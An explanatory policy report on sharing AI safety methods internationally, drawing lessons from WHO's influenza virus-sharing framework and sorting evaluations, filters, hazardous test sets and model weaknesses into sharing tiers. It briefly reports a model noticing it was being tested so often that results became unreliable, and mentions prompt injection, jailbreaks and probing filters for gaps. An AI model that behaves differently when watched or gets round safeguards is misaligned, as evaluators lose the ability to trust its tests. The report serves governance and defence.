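# International benefit-sharing for AI safety methods: lessons from virus sharing, the Nagoya Protocol and patent pools

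## What is benefit-sharing, and what would it mean for AI safety methods?

Benefit-sharing means that those who gain from a resource or technology pass part of the gain to others, often in return for something. The term comes from disputes over companies in rich countries making products from samples of plants, microbes and other genetic material that poorer countries had supplied. Governments have since written the idea into treaties on biodiversity and crops and into the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules for sharing influenza viruses. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the term, mostly to ask how poorer countries might get some of the wealth that AI produces.

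The same question arises for AI safety. A few companies and government institutes know how to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and how to restrain them, while people nearly everywhere use those systems. If that knowledge is to reach other countries, somebody has to decide what to share, on what terms, and how to keep it from people who would misuse it.

### A virus sample and a vaccine

In the mid-2000s Indonesia sent WHO samples of H5N1 avian influenza, as countries had done with influenza viruses for decades. An Australian company developed a vaccine from one of the Indonesian strains, but the virologist Malik Peiris recalled in the interview *One world, one health* that Indonesia could not afford it. Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples, which began the long negotiation behind WHO's present influenza framework. Indonesia and WHO announced an accord in Jakarta the next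 year. By then the disease had killed 63 of the 81 people known to have caught it in Indonesia, more deaths than in any other country, according to UN News' *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access*.

The case has every part of what lawyers call access and benefit-sharing. A provider grants access to a resource, a user turns it into something valuable, and the provider asks for a share, whether in money, vaccine doses or the skill to make them. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity set the pattern. Under it, governments control access to the genetic resources in their territory, and a user needs their informed consent beforehand and terms that both sides accept.

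There is much less agreement on what share would be fair. An often-cited definition by Schroeder, quoted in *Is benefit sharing with research participants lawful in South Africa?*, describes the purpose as "justice in exchange". The three main treaties promise "fair and equitable" sharing but do not define the phrase, according to *Challenges of Justice in the Context of Plant Genetic Resources*. This vagueness leaves room for claims based on both debt (you profited from something of mine) and need (people here will die without it). Indonesia could make both claims, but a country that wants an AI safety method may be able to claim only need.

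### What counts as an AI safety method

An AI safety method is a technique, tool, dataset or know-how that people use to test, monitor or restrain an AI system so that it does less harm. Know-how here means the practical knowledge that makes a technology work and that its patents or papers leave out. The examples below come mainly from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 scientists.

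- Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research ran some on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model remarked on being tested so often that the results could not serve as reliable evidence of its real behaviour.
- Red-teaming tools help people make a system misbehave on purpose, to find its weaknesses. Before a developer releases a model for download, for instance, a tester can retrain a copy for harm and see how far it gets.
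- Filters screen what goes into a model and what comes out. One might catch instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page before an AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself, follows them.
- Safety training recipes are ways of building a model so that it behaves better from the start. A developer can strip weapons-related text out of the training data, which the Singapore contributors rate as the hardest safeguard to remove once a model is public.
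- Monitoring means watching a system in use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs of trouble.
- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers can train a small program on a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to predict whether the model is being honest.
- Incident data are records of what has gone wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each keep a public database.

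Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of this. The United Nations panel found that these companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. The companies are in very few places. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. China has its own safety tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a test suite from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a risk framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise.

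Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the panel, and 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Safety methods built elsewhere may also work poorly in these countries. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and a scam in East Africa may use mobile-money services and a local language that a safeguard's designers never considered.

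The Singapore contributors judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and concluded that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A regulator who cannot run safety tests is poorly placed to provide those incentives.

### Three options that fit badly

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define AI benefit-sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate international access" to the economic or wider social benefits of AI. A gift with nothing asked in return would meet this definition. They found three motives among its advocates: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the diplomatic interests of the leading AI states. They also describe three things that could be shared.

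Benefit-sharing in AI could cover three things. The first is the resources that go into building AI: computing power, skilled people, data, and information about how developers train their models. States might pool computers, for example, as they pooled money for particle physics at CERN. The second is access to finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or open weights (releasing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it). The third is money, such as a share of company profits or tax revenue.

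Safety methods do not fit neatly into these categories. Suppose an education ministry wants to check a tutoring chatbot before schools buy it. Shared resources would help somewhat, and a safety training recipe counts as one because it is information about training. But Dennis and colleagues recommend sharing resources mainly so that countries can build their own AI, and the ministry wants to examine a system that someone else built.

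Shared access would get the ministry a cheaper chatbot, but permission to use a system does not by itself include permission to inspect it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by January 2025, yet an outside evaluator who wants to run the honesty detector on a closed model still needs the developer to provide access to the model's internals.

Money would pay for staff and has the advantage of flexibility, but it cannot buy a method that the holder does not sell. Most safety methods also generate little profit to divide, since the benefit of a good evaluation is largely the accidents it prevents.

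Safety methods also fit awkwardly into the kind of bargain the GovAI report mostly describes, in which leading states would offer AI benefits and recipients would sign up to safety standards in exchange. The model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. When the benefit is itself a safety method, what recipients are given begins to merge with what they are asked to do in return. A country that adopts a shared test for dangerous hacking abilities protects the donor as well as itself, because cyberattacks cross borders. Dennis and colleagues do have a precedent for this sort of sharing. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit.

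In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) question the term "benefit-sharing". They argue that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that talk of "benefits" ignores the extraction behind the profits. The concern about dependency applies fairly strongly to safety tools. A regulator that relies on a foreign company's monitoring service depends on that company's goodwill, and Dennis and colleagues accept that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them can end up more vulnerable than before.

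### Public goods and club goods

Whether anyone needs to bargain over AI safety methods depends partly on what kind of good they are. Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether the owner can keep others from using them (excludability). Oil is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to keep other fleets from catching them. An academic journal is a club good because one person's reading leaves no less for others, but its publisher can charge for access. Public goods, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, are neither rival nor excludable. Markets undersupply them because everyone can benefit without paying.

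In March 2025, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, made a qualified case that AI safety is a global public good. The paper argues that a company that invests in safety pays the whole cost but captures only part of the gain, so companies and countries will invest too little. The International Dialogues on AI Safety had also called AI safety a global public good in a 2024 statement from Venice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that safety research has high upfront costs and that its results spill over to others. It considers, as one remedy, a mutual insurer whose members, the AI companies, would have to fund safety research jointly.

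The claim holds up well for a published method. If a laboratory posts a paper on detecting deception in models, a reader in Nairobi takes nothing away from a reader in Boston, and nobody can take the paper back. But using the method requires computing power, research funding and specialised talent, which Blomquist and colleagues concede are both rival and excludable.

| What a country would need | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | Kind of good |
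|---|---|---|---|
| A published test or technique | No | No | Public |
| An unpublished safety training recipe | No | Yes | Club |
| Staff who can run evaluations | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Access to a closed model's internals | Partly: each evaluator takes up the developer's machines and staff | Yes | Between club and private |

Blomquist and colleagues reply that the public good is a world in which AI systems are safe. Tests, experts and standards are means to that end, and some of them can be private without making the end any less public. That seems right. But their further claim, that safety measures naturally protect people beyond the jurisdiction that developed them, is a stretch, because only some do. When a developer repairs a fault in a model that it serves worldwide, every user gets the repair. But a safeguard that works in English and fails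 in a language with little training data leaves speakers of that language unprotected, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

A distinction that Blomquist and colleagues take from the study of public goods is more useful here. Some problems need a single best shot, such as a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), which everybody could then apply. Publishing the solution to such a problem shares most of the benefit. Others, such as disease surveillance, depend on the weakest link, because an outbreak can spread from any country that failed to look for it. These problems require trained people and machines in every country where the danger could start, and those are the rival goods in the table.

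Holders also have reasons to keep methods unpublished. Some safety work produces capability spillover, meaning that it also helps the recipient build more powerful AI, and some methods would be risky to release for other reasons. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that competitors lose almost nothing by sharing much of their safety research. Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information, and AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate, since an accident that frightens the public hurts them all. The paper exempts sensitive intellectual property, which could cover a good deal of a frontier developer's know-how. Unpublished safety methods are therefore mostly like club goods, available only to the developers and the institutes they choose to let in.

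### What each side holds

In the older regimes, poorer countries held an input that richer ones needed. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) describes how, without Indonesia's strains, WHO could not properly track the virus or keep its diagnostic materials up to date. Withholding the strains did enough harm to bring governments to negotiate. It is much less clear what a frontier developer needs from most of the countries where people use its models. Customers are one possibility. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in April 2025, as a state that might make demands. Developers may also need local languages and reports of local incidents, though nobody has yet shown that these give countries as much leverage as virus samples did.

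Wiaterek and Snoeij find that past benefit-sharing efforts rarely corrected imbalances of power, even though the poorer side often had something it could withhold as leverage.

We can use four tests to compare the older regimes with each other and with proposals for AI. Access covers whether the thing shared reached the people who needed it, in a form they could use. Reciprocity covers what each side gave, and whether either would have kept giving without getting something back. Enforcement covers who would notice a breach of the terms and what they could do about it. Failure covers how the arrangement broke down and who bore the consequences.

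In 2006, the influenza network did badly on all four. Companies got the samples free, while Indonesia could not afford the vaccine. Nobody who used a sample owed its supplier anything. Fidler notes that no treaty governed the network, so there were no treaty terms to enforce against a company that sought a patent or a country that stopped sending viruses. When Indonesia stopped sending them, every country that relied on the network for early warning of a pandemic strain bore part of the risk.

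## Which AI safety methods can be shared without helping misuse?

The influenza network moved live viruses around the world, and a careless or hostile laboratory could have started an outbreak with one. Some AI safety methods are similarly dual-use, meaning they can both protect and harm. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon also lets anyone who wants such a model measure their progress. Other methods, such as software that sends questions to a model and records the answers, help regulators a good deal and carry almost no risk of misuse.

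A single policy for all safety methods, whether of sharing or of secrecy, would therefore get many cases wrong.

### Four ways that sharing can do harm

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of cooperation on AI safety between rival states such as the United States and China. One risk is that the work advances dangerous capabilities, either by improving the most capable systems everywhere or by helping a rival catch up with the leader. The paper rates these two possibilities separately.

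The usual example of a safety method with other uses is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to get higher ratings. Developers use it to make models behave well, but a model that is easier to steer is also more useful to whoever runs it, as Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. They add that interpretability research done for safety seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

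Sharing can also expose sensitive information. Two governments that want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to their digital infrastructure would have to describe that infrastructure to each other. Guest and Williams worry that experts discussing safety could accidentally reveal how capable their country's AI is, or that the AI in its critical infrastructure fails easily.

Cooperation can also give the recipient ways to do harm. The recipient could plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use, or divert computing power lent for safety research to other purposes.

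The fourth danger arises even when the method works and nobody abuses it. People tend to keep an unreliable system away from important jobs. If a safety method makes the system somewhat more reliable, an army or a power company may start to depend on it while serious faults remain. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, compares this to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster and more dangerously. Similarly, a health ministry might buy a chatbot because it comes with a good filter, then find that it gives poor medical advice in the local language.

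### How the research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research for their risks. They call the assessment preliminary, and the ratings are based on expert judgement, not measurements.

| Area | Advances the most capable systems | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
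| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score lowest for risk because they mostly set down what all the parties already know. The remaining worry is that states and companies could use standard-setting to advance their own interests, as they have before.

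Verification means checking a claim about a system, for instance that its developer used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train it. Checking a claim does not improve the system, and the parties can agree in advance which facts to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may learn how its owner secures it, and a partner who helped build a checking device may have left a backdoor for faking compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying people who find flaws.

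Evaluations are riskier to share because evaluators have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so also improve the model for other purposes. For example, telling a model to think step by step raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since added it to their models' standing instructions. Tests in biology or hacking also require sensitive specialist knowledge. Tests for false or biased content don't have either problem.

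Infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software tools, carries the highest risk of misuse because it has so many uses. Computing power that runs safety experiments can also train other models, although partners on a shared machine are more likely to notice this.

These ratings assume that the recipient builds its own advanced AI. A ministry with no data centre could not use shared research to overtake a frontier developer, so the first two columns matter less for most countries. Exposure still matters, because someone could steal the ministry's copy of a dangerous file.

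### Sorting six methods

The ratings also hide large differences within each area. Infrastructure, for example, includes both a supercomputer and harmless testing software. It is more useful to sort individual methods into those a holder can publish, those it can share with vetted institutions, and those it should not share.

| Method | Tier | What could change the tier |
|---|---|---|
| General test harness | Publish | Hazardous tests packed in with it |
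| Multilingual bias benchmark | Publish, with some questions held back | Little |
| Trained content filter | Vetted institutions | A filter for everyday harms can be public |
| Test set with hazardous biology or cyber material | Vetted institutions | A version without the most sensitive questions can be public |
| Unpublished safety training recipe | Not shareable | Little capability spillover |
| Weaknesses of a named model | Not shareable | A repair, or the passing of a set period |

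A harness is a program that runs tests on a model and collects the results. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are already shared across borders. Bucknall and colleagues think that such frameworks probably expose nothing sensitive, and that cooperating on them would probably not spread techniques for getting a model's best performance. A malicious user could use a harness to run dangerous tests, but would have to get the tests elsewhere.

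A multilingual bias benchmark does not measure any dangerous skill, and building one requires people who know the languages and cultures involved, which is a good reason to do it internationally. The reason to keep some of the questions private is to keep scores meaningful, not to prevent misuse. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers can train on published questions and so raise their scores without improving their systems. MLCommons, the consortium behind that benchmark, also runs a general safety test called AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, split between a public practice set and a private official one.

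Content filters are harder to classify because the risk of sharing them depends on what they block. Some developers already publish filters for everyday harms such as hate speech, and there is little reason to stop them. A filter for weapons material is riskier to share, because anyone with a copy can privately test different wordings until one gets through. When the filter runs on its owner's servers, the owner can at least see the attempts. Maple and colleagues took a similar precaution with the automated judge that scores their benchmark. They published its scoring rules and error rates, but let only authorised reviewers see its component models, prompts and decision thresholds.

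Relying on a secret filter is risky too, because its details can leak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests testing a system before release against attackers who know exactly how its safeguards work. If a filter passes such a test, its holder could share it much more widely.

### Hazardous test sets

A test set on dangerous biology may include answers that readers could learn from. The questions alone can do some harm by showing which topics worry experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls this an attention hazard.

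Developers of safety tests can reduce the risk of misuse by removing the most dangerous material before sharing them. The academics and consultants who built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, filtered out the most sensitive information before publishing it. Other researchers could then use it freely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, applied it to a range of models. However, a filtered test measures only indirectly what a model knows about the most dangerous topics.

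Developers therefore add private tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides its biology tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills and private tests of high-risk skills. It concludes that releasing the model openly was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. A government whose citizens download the model can rerun the public tests, but it has to trust the reported results of the private ones.

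A test is easier to share if its makers sort the questions by danger from the start. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts for testing whether models refuse the right requests. Of these, 249 concern narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a model should refuse them for all general users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model might discuss with verified scientists. The last 144 are safe questions that a model should always answer. A regulator could use the safe questions to check whether a chatbot refuses too much, and would need serious vetting only to get the 249 prompts in the first group. The team also runs a public tracker of how often leading models refuse and answer, so any country can see the results without holding the questions.

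Vetting usually requires people to apply for access and agree to conditions. Under the terms in *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety test, applicants for the restricted material should state their purpose, data-handling plan and institution, and agree not to pass the material on or use it to make models more capable. They may receive only the part they need. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, proposes something similar for AI tools used in biology, with access that depends on the tool's risk and on checks of who the user is.

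Such terms suit established universities. A new regulator in a small country may have no research record and nobody to vouch for it, even though it needs the methods more. Vetting by reputation would then mostly help those who already have them. Holders also need a way to respond when somebody breaks the promise, which is a separate problem.

Much the same reasoning applies to cyber tests. RAND notes that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

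### Training recipes and known weaknesses

Frontier developers' strongest case for secrecy concerns their unpublished training recipes, because the spillover from sharing them can be large. RAND adds that feedback training works for any set of values, so a government could use it to make a model follow party ideology.

Some safety methods can be shared with little risk of helping misuse. Guest and Williams give as examples methods for spotting anomalous behaviour, stopping a system from seeking excessive influence and keeping several AI systems safe when they interact. Removing weapons-related text from training data probably belongs with these, since it reduces what a model knows about weapons. A developer that withholds these methods needs a reason other than preventing misuse, such as commercial advantage.

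Holders can also share different parts of a method on different terms, so that one project uses all three tiers. *DACE* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's safety by training it against an attacking model, but withholds the attacker's weights. It makes public an archive of the attacks with the operational details removed, and offers the full archive only to people who agree not to misuse it.

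Findings about a named model's weaknesses are the most immediately useful to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum would share the details only with those who need them to make a decision, such as the developer, the deployer, the evaluator or national security bodies. Others could learn them after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. A ministry that already runs a chatbot would count as a deployer, but one still deciding whether to buy a chatbot might not, even though the findings could inform its decision.

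The rule also works only if somebody can make the repair. With open weights nobody can, because the developer does not control the copies. Maple and colleagues faced this problem because all eight systems in their benchmark had open weights. They found that jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. They published an overall grade for each system but withheld its results for particular hazards, partly because their measurements were not yet precise enough to carry proper margins of error and partly because published results cannot be taken back.

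Even here, secrecy makes protective work harder. Child-safety experts told the team that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and the team expects to publish those results in later versions.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union, its main enemy, basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do this because both sides plainly gained from preventing an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

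The United States did not do the same for China or Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that the locks would increase the overall danger, because Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had firmer control over launches. RAND also blames a lack of earlier contact between experts, which hindered sharing with both countries even though circumstances tended to favour it.

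RAND suggests that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer for its own protection, as it did with Soviet weapons. RAND also suggests that the United States start talking to Chinese specialists now, because cooperation in a crisis may depend on existing relationships. It may be safer for these talks to avoid technical matters and cover risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a system becomes alarming. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

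This fits the low rating that Bucknall and colleagues give to protocols, but they also favour joint research on verification, which is technical. History seems to support them. The United States gave the Soviet Union a technical design, which was safe to share because it was simple and separable from the weapon. A test harness has the same two properties. Cooperation on procedures alone would also do little for a country that has no tests to run under them.

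### Does secrecy cost more than it saves?

Critics of secrecy argue that it achieves little. RAND itself notes that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques, so withholding them may only delay their spread. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that openness lets outsiders check and repeat the work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. The reviewers accept that attackers can use interpretability methods to get round safeguards, but they do not think this justifies restricting the research.

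Secrecy also weakens safety testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. Controlled access does not fully solve this. When Maple and colleagues published, the outside scrutiny they could report of their withheld material included one member organisation's review of how they had implemented the attacks. Keeping a method from the least prepared countries also leaves everyone exposed to weakest-link dangers such as epidemics.

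RAND replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. That is a fairly strong reason to withhold a training recipe that makes models more capable, but it is no reason to withhold a harness or a bias test, where there is no lead to protect. A holder who cites national security to withhold those is stretching the argument.

There is little evidence on either side. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and the company began helping defenders fix them. Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its own programme of cyber tools for trusted users. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) notes that public records cannot show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release plans, and uses a mathematical model to examine when a warning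 would change a rival's plans.

In the model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders repair the fault and reveals no technical secrets. But laboratories that are ahead find such dangers more often, so a warning makes a rival think the sender is more likely to be ahead. The rival gains from speeding up its own research only if it thinks this is likely enough. Laboratories that are ahead lose more when the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often than those that are not.

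For a wide range of values the rival ends up speeding up after some warnings and not others. If it always did so, too many leading laboratories would stay silent, and a warning would no longer suggest a lead worth chasing. The share of warnings after which the rival speeds up is *b*/*b*†, where *b* is the sender's reward for warning and

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*) *u* (*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*).

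Here *q* is the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is ahead, *K*_H is the loss to a leading laboratory when its rival speeds up, and *K*_L is the loss to a lagging laboratory when its rival speeds up.

Suppose that *q* is 0.6, *u* is 0.5, the losses are 2 and 1, and the cost of issuing a warning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Then *b*† is 4. With a reward of 2, laboratories issue warnings for 12% of their dangerous findings, and the rival speeds up after half of those warnings, or 6% of findings. If a government raises the reward to 3, laboratories issue warnings for 18% of findings, and the rival speeds up after three quarters of them, or 13.5% of findings. Half of the warnings come from leading laboratories at either reward, so an observer who studied only the published warnings would not notice that the rival was speeding up more often.

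If a laboratory's only reason to warn a rival is that an accident would hurt it too, it will warn only when the repair lowers the risk of an accident by more than the rival's haste raises it. Its warnings therefore reduce the overall risk, so Ding's model does not show that silence is safer. Outside payments remove this assurance, because they can prompt warnings that do more harm than good.

In Ding's model, a confidential channel with a smaller audience can sharply reduce how often each public warning provokes a rival, which supports giving findings about named AI models to a few recipients first. The model concerns warnings between competing laboratories, and Ding has not tested it on real ones. It also suggests caution about paying developers to disclose dangers, because a payment reduces accident risk only when the developer itself has little to lose from an accident, and even then the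 payment needs a cap.

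## How did the WHO's influenza framework trade virus samples for vaccines?

Governments spent about four years negotiating the terms for sharing influenza viruses. In May 2011, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework at the World Health Assembly. Under it, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that receive the viruses promise WHO a share of the vaccines or other products they would make in a pandemic, or some other help. Companies that use WHO's influenza laboratories also pay a yearly contribution.

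### What Indonesia objected to

Indonesia's refusal to send H5N1 samples concerned ownership of the viruses as well as the price of one vaccine. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed national rights over viruses found in Indonesia, following the model of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Critics answered that a country that withholds a dangerous virus puts everyone at risk, including its own people.

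The negotiators accepted part of each argument. In WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011), member states accept that each country has sovereign rights over its own biological material, but also that governments need to act together against threats to health, and they commit to sharing viruses and benefits "on an equal footing".

The World Health Assembly adopted the framework under the article of WHO's constitution that lets it make recommendations, so governments have no treaty duty to send viruses. But the contracts attached to the framework bind the laboratories and companies that accept them.

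### From a patient to a vaccine maker

When a hospital finds a patient with H5N1, the country's National Influenza Centre, a government-designated laboratory, should quickly send a sample to a WHO specialist influenza laboratory of the country's choice. By sending the sample, the country consents to other users receiving the virus, provided they accept a standard material transfer agreement, a fixed-form contract that binds whoever receives the sample. The country may also give the virus directly to a company, as long as it gives priority to supplying the WHO laboratory.

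One contract covers transfers of virus samples within WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. A laboratory normally accepts the contract by accepting its place in the network, without signing anything. It must record each shipment in a public online tracking system, and it should not seek patents or other intellectual property rights on the samples. It must also try to involve scientists from the country that supplied a virus in the research and in writing the papers, and credit their work. If a laboratory seriously breaks the terms, WHO's director-general can suspend or remove it from the network.

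The specialist laboratories assess how dangerous the virus is and prepare candidate vaccine viruses, versions suitable for making vaccine. They give these viruses to any manufacturer that asks, without favouring any, and offer them to the supplying country's laboratories at the same time.

Every recipient outside the network, including vaccine makers and universities, must sign the other contract, SMTA2, with WHO itself. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, each shipment includes a notice of this requirement. Recipients may pass the virus only to others who have signed, and disputes that negotiation cannot settle go to binding arbitration. WHO and each manufacturer review their agreement at least every four years so that it is ready to use when a pandemic starts.

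In 2019 the Assembly amended these rules, and the second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* requires a contract for some indirect uses of the viruses too.

### A menu of commitments

Recipients choose what to promise from a list, and the minimum depends on what they make.

| Recipient | Must choose | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines or antiviral medicines | At least two | Donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine to WHO as the factory produces it; reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices; donate a set number of antiviral treatments; reserve a set number at affordable prices; license technology to makers in developing countries on fair terms; license it free of royalties to those makers or to WHO |
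| Makers of other products, such as test kits | One | Donate kits; reserve kits at affordable prices; strengthen influenza laboratories in developing countries; help to transfer technology and know-how; take either of the licensing options above |
| Universities and other recipients | None | Consider contributing, for example by training laboratory staff |

The 10% is a starting point for negotiation, and the text allows 5% to 20%. A vaccine maker can also meet its minimum without donating any doses, by reserving 10% for WHO to buy and licensing some of its technology.

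WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017), by an independent group of eight experts, reported that by October 2016 no company had agreed to transfer technology under the licensing options. The reviewers thought the most likely reason was that few of the eligible companies had patented technologies that WHO could license. Cost may also have mattered, since a promise of future doses costs a company little until a pandemic begins, while a technology licence can create a competitor straight away.

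The contracts also took a long time to negotiate. Five years after the Assembly adopted the framework, four of 32 vaccine manufacturers had signed. WHO had started with the largest companies, including GlaxoSmithKline, Sanofi Pasteur and the Serum Institute of India, because they could supply the most vaccine. Some smaller firms had sold their entire output to their own government and had nothing left to promise, and others saw no benefit in paying to meet WHO's quality requirements for a vaccine they did not plan to export.

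### The annual payment

Companies that use the network also pay WHO an annual Partnership Contribution, whether or not there is a pandemic. The framework sets the total at half the network's running costs. These were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies together owe about $28 million a year.

In October 2012 WHO's advisory group met companies and campaigners to work out how to divide the bill, and the industry suggested a payment plan, as Hermann (2012), in *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use*, reported. Under the formula that the WHO review describes, each company places itself in one of 23 bands according to its average yearly sales of influenza products. Each band has a weight, and the company pays in proportion to it:

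company's payment = total contribution × company's weight ÷ sum of all companies' weights

If the weights of all the companies added up to 200, for example, a company with a weight of 10 would pay 5% of the total, or $1.4 million.

Each year WHO sends out a questionnaire to find out who owes money. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, it goes to existing contributors, to companies and institutions doing influenza research and development, and to every recipient in the virus-tracking system. Many do not reply; for the 2014 payment, WHO contacted 250 organisations, received 102 replies and identified 42 that should pay.

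Unlike the contracts, the payment is not legally binding. The reviewers found that if a company refused to pay, WHO could do little except negotiate well and threaten to embarrass it. Even so, WHO collected 96% of the money due for 2013 and 2014. The reviewers credited much of this to the industry's role in designing the formula.

WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, its spending plan for 2024 to 2030, allocates 10% of a full year's payment, or $2.8 million, to the framework's secretariat. Of the remaining $25.2 million, 70% ($17.6 million) pays for preparedness and 30% ($7.6 million) goes into a response fund for the next pandemic. WHO had not spent any of the response fund when it wrote the plan.

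Companies' total payment has not kept up with the network's running costs. The framework provides for the payment to change with those costs, but WHO still asks for $28 million. In a survey for the 2016 review, 41 of the network's 152 laboratories reported total running costs of about $39 million. The reviewers called that figure preliminary, but companies are probably now paying well under half of the network's costs.

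### What the framework has produced

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework has supported 86 countries, collected $350 million and produced more than 100 contracts with outside users. WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The $350 million equals about twelve and a half years of full payments, so companies have evidently paid most of what they have owed since 2012.

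The vaccine supply depends on only about 15 of the contracts. The WHO page on the agreements, which gives a slightly lower total, lists 15 with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of diagnostics and 76 with academic and research institutions. The research institutions do not have to offer anything, although 29 of them did, mostly training.

The preparedness money has had more visible effects because countries have already used what it bought. According to the WHO spending plan, 13 more institutions became National Influenza Centres between 2014 and 2021, bringing the total to 148 in 124 countries. In Africa and the eastern Mediterranean, 15 countries began sending influenza samples to WHO's specialist laboratories.

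The anniversary page quotes officials from several countries that received money. Those from Armenia and Bolivia praise the help with influenza surveillance and laboratories, and the head of Egypt's drug regulator says the framework helped it become the first in Africa to reach WHO's maturity level 3 for both vaccines and medicines. WHO chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of overall success, but all three officials describe improvements already made.

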